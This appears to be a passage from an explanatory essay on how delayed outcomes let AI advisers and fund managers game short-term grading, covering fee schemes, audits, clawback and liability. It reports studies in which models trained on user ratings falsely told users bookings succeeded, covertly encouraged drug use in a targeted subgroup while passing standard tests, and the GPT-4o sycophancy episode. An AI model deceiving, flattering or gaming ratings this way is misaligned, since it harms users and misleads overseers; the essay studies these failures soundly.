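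Changing how the manager is paid doesn't solve the problem either. Even if investors pay nothing for ten years, an unskilled manager who imitates a 3% advantage still has a 74% chance of collecting fees at the end. Requiring managers to invest their own money in the fund doesn't keep unskilled managers out, because on average their stake loses nothing compared with the benchmark and they still collect fees from everyone else.

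Penalties deter skilled managers as much as unskilled ones. Suppose every manager has to deposit $10 million, and loses it if the fund crashes. A skilled manager who can reliably beat the benchmark by 10% a year could earn an extra $6.1 million on that money in five years, and so won't take the job for a smaller fee. At a fee of exactly $6.1 million, an unskilled manager has a 62% chance of gaining $6.1 million and a 38% chance of losing $10 million, and so breaks even on average. Both managers therefore need the same minimum fee, and no fee attracts only the skilled one. This assumes that the unskilled manager cares only about the average result, and a cautious one might stay away.

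The published version, *Gaming performance fees by portfolio managers* (2010), concludes that no pay scheme can separate skilled from unskilled managers by their past returns alone. Postponing bonuses or clawing them back won't stop the gaming unless investors can also see what the managers hold and how they trade. Foster and Young add that it makes no difference to investors whether a manager is a fraud or sincerely believes in a bad strategy.

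An AI adviser could build the same kind of record by telling homeowners to cancel their flood insurance. Suppose the insurance costs $500 a year and each home has a 1% annual chance of a flood that does $80,000 of damage. Cancelling saves $500 a year but leaves the homeowner with an average of $800 a year in uninsured damage. If all the users live along one river, there is a 95% chance that five years will pass without a flood, and everyone will be pleased with the advice. If they live along 1,000 separate rivers, about ten of those rivers will flood each year, so the losses will show up almost immediately. As with forecast questions that share a cause, the grader should count independent risks rather than users.

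The AI adviser is easier to check than Oz in one respect, because the developer can store every answer. A reviewer who knows the flood risk can see on the first day that cancelling the insurance is a bad idea.

### Training on instant approval

The most direct experiments on AI concern the shortest window, in which users rate an answer before acting on it. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) repeatedly trained small language models on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one setting, a user asked for help with a task such as booking a flight, and the booking software returned an error that the user couldn't see. Users gave poor ratings when the model mentioned the error, so it learned to say that the booking had succeeded. A real traveller would discover the failure only after rating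 the answer.

Williams and colleagues then had another model remove harmful-looking conversations from the training data. The lying stopped, but the model learned to talk users out of booking instead, for example by raising doubts about the weather at their destination. In another setting, only 2% of users would reward encouragement of harmful behaviour, such as drug use. The model learned to identify these users and encourage them, while giving everyone else proper advice. It scored no differently from the original model on standard tests for flattery and toxic language.

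Language models played all the users in these experiments, and the largest model the team trained had 27 billion parameters. The results show that training on immediate approval can teach a model to hide a failure until after the rating, but they don't show how often this happens in commercial products. Liang and colleagues found a similar gap with real people, who gave lower ratings once they learned what they had bought.

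OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that an April 2025 update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, made the model sycophantic, meaning that it flattered users, endorsed their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. Among other changes, OpenAI had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the scores it used in training. The update did well in automated tests and in a trial with a small group of users. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway because users liked it. OpenAI completed the release on Friday, 25 April, recognised the problem by Sunday and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

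In its first statement, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". OpenAI was more cautious in its later account, describing the use of the ratings as one of several changes that may have combined to weaken the main training signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. It didn't report an experiment that isolated the effect of the ratings. OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy and to let testers' doubts block future releases even when the numbers look good.

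This failure surfaced only a few days after the grading, because anyone reading the answers could see the flattery. If the model encouraged someone to leave a job or a marriage, the consequences might have taken months to appear. OpenAI's account doesn't include any follow-up of such users.

### What people think a few weeks later

Studies from 2026 have begun to measure longer-term effects. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports a three-week trial with 1,364 people in the United States. Most of them discussed personal problems every other day with a randomly assigned AI system that agreed with them, stayed neutral or challenged them. In ratings after each session, users of the sycophantic system found it more helpful and felt better understood than users of the neutral one. But they also reported less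 satisfaction with their real-world social lives (5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70).

That difference is small, and the researchers labelled the measure exploratory before the trial. Users of the sycophantic system also spent as much time with other people as users of the neutral one. Still, a developer who looked only at the session ratings would have picked the system whose users ended up less satisfied. Many users would have picked it too. In a separate experiment, 54.6% of the 500 people who tried all three styles chose to continue with the sycophantic one.

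*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) found that an AI system that tried to form a relationship with users lifted their mood more than one that avoided doing so. The advantage shrank over repeated sessions, and users' well-being showed no lasting improvement.

People sometimes rate advice lower after it turns out badly, but only if they notice that it has. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, used software to classify over 500,000 rated conversations with Anthropic's Claude. Users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations in which Claude might have led them into false beliefs or made personal decisions for them. Ratings were well below average when users had acted on Claude's words against their own values, for instance by sending a message Claude had drafted and then regretting it, but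 above average when users had adopted false beliefs, apparently without realising it.

The method partly explains the low ratings, because the software often identified harmful actions by the user's expressions of regret. The high ratings for false beliefs are more informative, since they suggest that waiting won't correct a grade if the user never discovers the mistake. Sharma and colleagues could examine only single conversations, so they don't know what these users thought months later.

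Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Stayin' Aligned Over Time*, tested a browser extension that asks people to rate a conversation with an AI after it ends, and again when it detects a related event. After a conversation about a holiday, for example, that event could be a booking confirmation. Eight people used the extension for two weeks and gave 71 second ratings. Their trust in the answers changed (p = 0.045), mostly downwards. This is very weak evidence, because people rated six qualities, and if the researchers tested all six, chance alone would produce at least one result like this about a quarter of the time. The method could be useful in a larger study, but a booking confirmation arrives before the holiday, so even the second rating may come too early.

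These studies show that instant ratings can favour answers that people would value less, or that serve them worse, a little later, but they don't show that any AI system in use today has System B's pattern of failures, or that a developer has chosen such a system because of a one-year window. Those are inferences from the arithmetic. How often they hold depends on how much advice looks good for a year and then fails, and there is little evidence on that.

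### Longer windows and missing people

The simplest remedy is a longer window, which can vary by question. An hour is enough to grade a suggested driving route, while a pension plan may need 20 years. A grader can also give a provisional grade and keep checking. But it would take three and a half years to see that B is worse than A, and by then the developer will probably have replaced both. Surrogate outcomes, such as a borrower's savings after a year, could provide an earlier warning if they reliably predict default.

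Long studies also lose participants. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a service for chatting with AI characters, and tried to survey them again about a year later, but only 439 (37%) replied. The study adjusted its results for differences between those who replied and those who didn't, but such adjustments rely on assumptions about the people who didn't reply. If 10% of the 439 had come to some harm, the true share among all 1,182 could be anywhere from 4% to 67%.

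The people who stay may also behave unusually. *Long-term Measurements* (Mitchell, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) points out that participants who know researchers are recording their conversations may use a chatbot differently from people who use it for their own purposes. The paper suggests estimating changes in users from the text of their conversations, which would reduce the need for surveys and make it easier to follow people for longer. But this raises privacy concerns, and a model's guess about someone's loneliness may be wrong.

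Another shortcut is to ask raters to imagine the advice's long-term effects. In *When AI Gives Advice* (2025), raters thought GPT-4o and its successor, GPT-5, were about equally good overall, but preferred GPT-4o when asked about long-term benefit. The question affects which model raters prefer, but nobody knows whether their predictions were right.

### Estimating the failures still to come

Survival analysis, a set of statistical methods for data on how long things last, treats advice that hasn't failed yet as an unfinished case instead of a success. In B's first year, 1.90% of its advice fails in the first six months and 1.72% in the next six. If the delays are exponential, failures shrink by the same factor every six months, here 1.72/1.90 = 0.905. The eventual total is then

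1.90% / (1 − 0.905) = 20%

A grader could therefore discover after one year that B will fail twice as often as A.

This takes a lot of data. With 1,000 users, the grader would expect 19 failures in the first half-year and 17 in the second. Luck could easily reverse those numbers. Failures would then seem to be speeding up, and the formula would be useless. The grader would need about 87,000 users to have an 80% chance of showing that failures are slowing down at all.

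A popular AI service has far more users than that, so the assumption about delays is the greater concern. If the payments on many of B's loans jump in the third year, no curve fitted to the first year will predict the resulting defaults. Records from people who took similar loans five years ago would help, because they show when such loans tend to fail, even though they come from older advisers and a different economy.

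### Random long-term audits

A grader who can't follow everyone for ten years can follow a random sample. After ten years, 10.0% of A's advice and 17.3% of B's will have failed, and following about 340 people per system would give an 80% chance of detecting that gap. If only 37% of them reply, the grader has to enrol about 930 per system, and those who reply may still differ from those who don't.

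The auditor should draw the sample when the system gives the advice, before anyone knows the outcome, and shouldn't tell the developer who is in it, because the developer could then give those users extra help. The sample should also include extra people from small, at-risk groups. If a system harms only 2% of its users, as in the experiment with simulated drug users, a random sample of 100 has a 13% chance of including none of them.

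Audits can also deter carelessness if developers have to pay for the failures that audits uncover. An auditor who checks 2% of cases would have to charge the developer 50 times the harm caused by each failure found, so that on average the developer pays for all the harm. A small company might be unable to pay that much, and a large one would dispute every case.

### Deferred pay and clawback

A customer can hold back part of the price until it is clear how the advice turned out (deferred pay), or pay at once and demand money back later (clawback). Suppose a bank pays a developer $10 for each piece of loan advice and recovers $50 for each failure within an agreed period. If the period is one year, the developer keeps an average of $5.00 per piece of advice from A and $8.19 from B, so B is more profitable. If it is ten years, the developer keeps $5.00 from A and $1.35 from B, and has a strong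 reason to offer A.

Clawback works only if the developer still exists. Suppose refunds have no time limit, but the developer has a 20% chance of going out of business each year. It can then expect to refund $4.91 for each piece of A's advice and $4.73 for each piece of B's, so B is more profitable again. Deferred pay avoids this because the bank already has the money, but few new companies could wait ten years for their income.

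Foster and Young's result limits what either scheme can do. Both help with A and B because the outcomes of thousands of separate borrowers will eventually reveal how often the advice fails. They help much less when one rare event would ruin everyone at once, as with the flood insurance. Evidence on real fund managers is somewhat more encouraging. Ma, Tang and Gómez (2016), in *Portfolio Manager Compensation and Mutual Fund Performance*, found that managers with performance-based pay had better results afterwards, especially if their employers measured performance over longer periods. But the employers didn't assign these contracts at random, so better managers may have been more willing to accept them.

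An AI model has no pay to defer. The closest equivalent is to treat a good grade as provisional and lower it in the training data if the advice later fails, which corrects only the models the developer trains afterwards. Deferring the bonuses of the employees who decide which model to release could have a more immediate effect, especially if they expect to change jobs before the failures appear. The operator, here the bank, can see who defaults and report it. But a bank that gets $50 for each failure has a reason to blame the adviser for defaults that had other causes, such as a borrower losing their job.

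### When the right to sue runs out

People usually have a limited time to sue over bad advice, so the law has grading windows too. If the time runs from the day of the advice, a six-year limit would cover 70% of B's failures and a 15-year limit would cover 95%. If it runs from discovery, the client can sue however late the failure appears, provided they act soon after learning of it. Some laws combine the two. England's Latent Damage Act 1986, which covers hidden damage from negligence other than personal injury, allows claims within three years of discovery but generally not more than 15 years after the negligent act.

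A time limit on claims that starts when the advice is given lets developers and insurers know when their risk ends, but it rewards advice that fails after the deadline. Starting the limit when the client discovers the problem removes that reward, but developers then have to keep records and insurance for decades, and courts have to judge old advice when witnesses have forgotten what happened. Neither rule helps clients who never realise that the advice was bad, or who can't prove that it caused their loss.

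Someone also has to decide whether the developer or the operator pays when advice causes harm. The developer can retrain the model, so making the developer liable encourages safer advice for everyone. But the operator knows more about its customers and decides what to use the model for. A bank that instructs an AI adviser to promote its own riskiest loans deserves more of the blame than the company that built the model. If the law holds only one of them liable, the other has less reason to be careful.

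### Liability against reputation

An experiment with 936 people suggests that liability can protect customers much better than reputation does. Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter (2011), in *The Economics of Credence Goods*, had some participants sell treatments to others. Each customer had either a minor or a serious problem, and only the seller knew which. An expensive treatment solved both problems, but a cheap one solved only the minor problem. The researchers compared 16 versions of this market, with and without four features:

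- liability, under which sellers had to provide a treatment that solved the problem
- verifiability, under which sellers could charge only for the treatment they had provided
- reputation, which let customers recognise sellers they had dealt with before
- competition, which let customers choose between several sellers.

In theory, either liability or verifiability should have been enough to make the market efficient. In the experiment, liability made a large difference, but verifiability made little or none, and reputation had little effect. Competition lowered prices and increased trade, but without liability, sellers still often provided treatments that didn't solve the problem.

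Liability in this experiment was much stronger than any law, because the rules made it impossible for sellers to provide too little treatment. Customers never had to discover a failure, find a lawyer or prove anything. Reputation was weaker than it might be for an AI system, because customers knew only how a seller had treated them, not other people. Public reviews might work better, although Dulleck and colleagues cite an earlier experiment on experience goods in which letting buyers see how sellers had treated everyone else made no difference. Customers in the laboratory also learned at once whether the treatment had worked. When failures take five years to appear, both lawsuits and reviews come late, so the advantage of liability could be larger or smaller than in the laboratory.

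The liability rule didn't prevent needless treatment, and neither does a grade based only on recovery. Under a similar law, a developer could reduce its risk of missing tumours by having its system recommend a scan to almost everyone.
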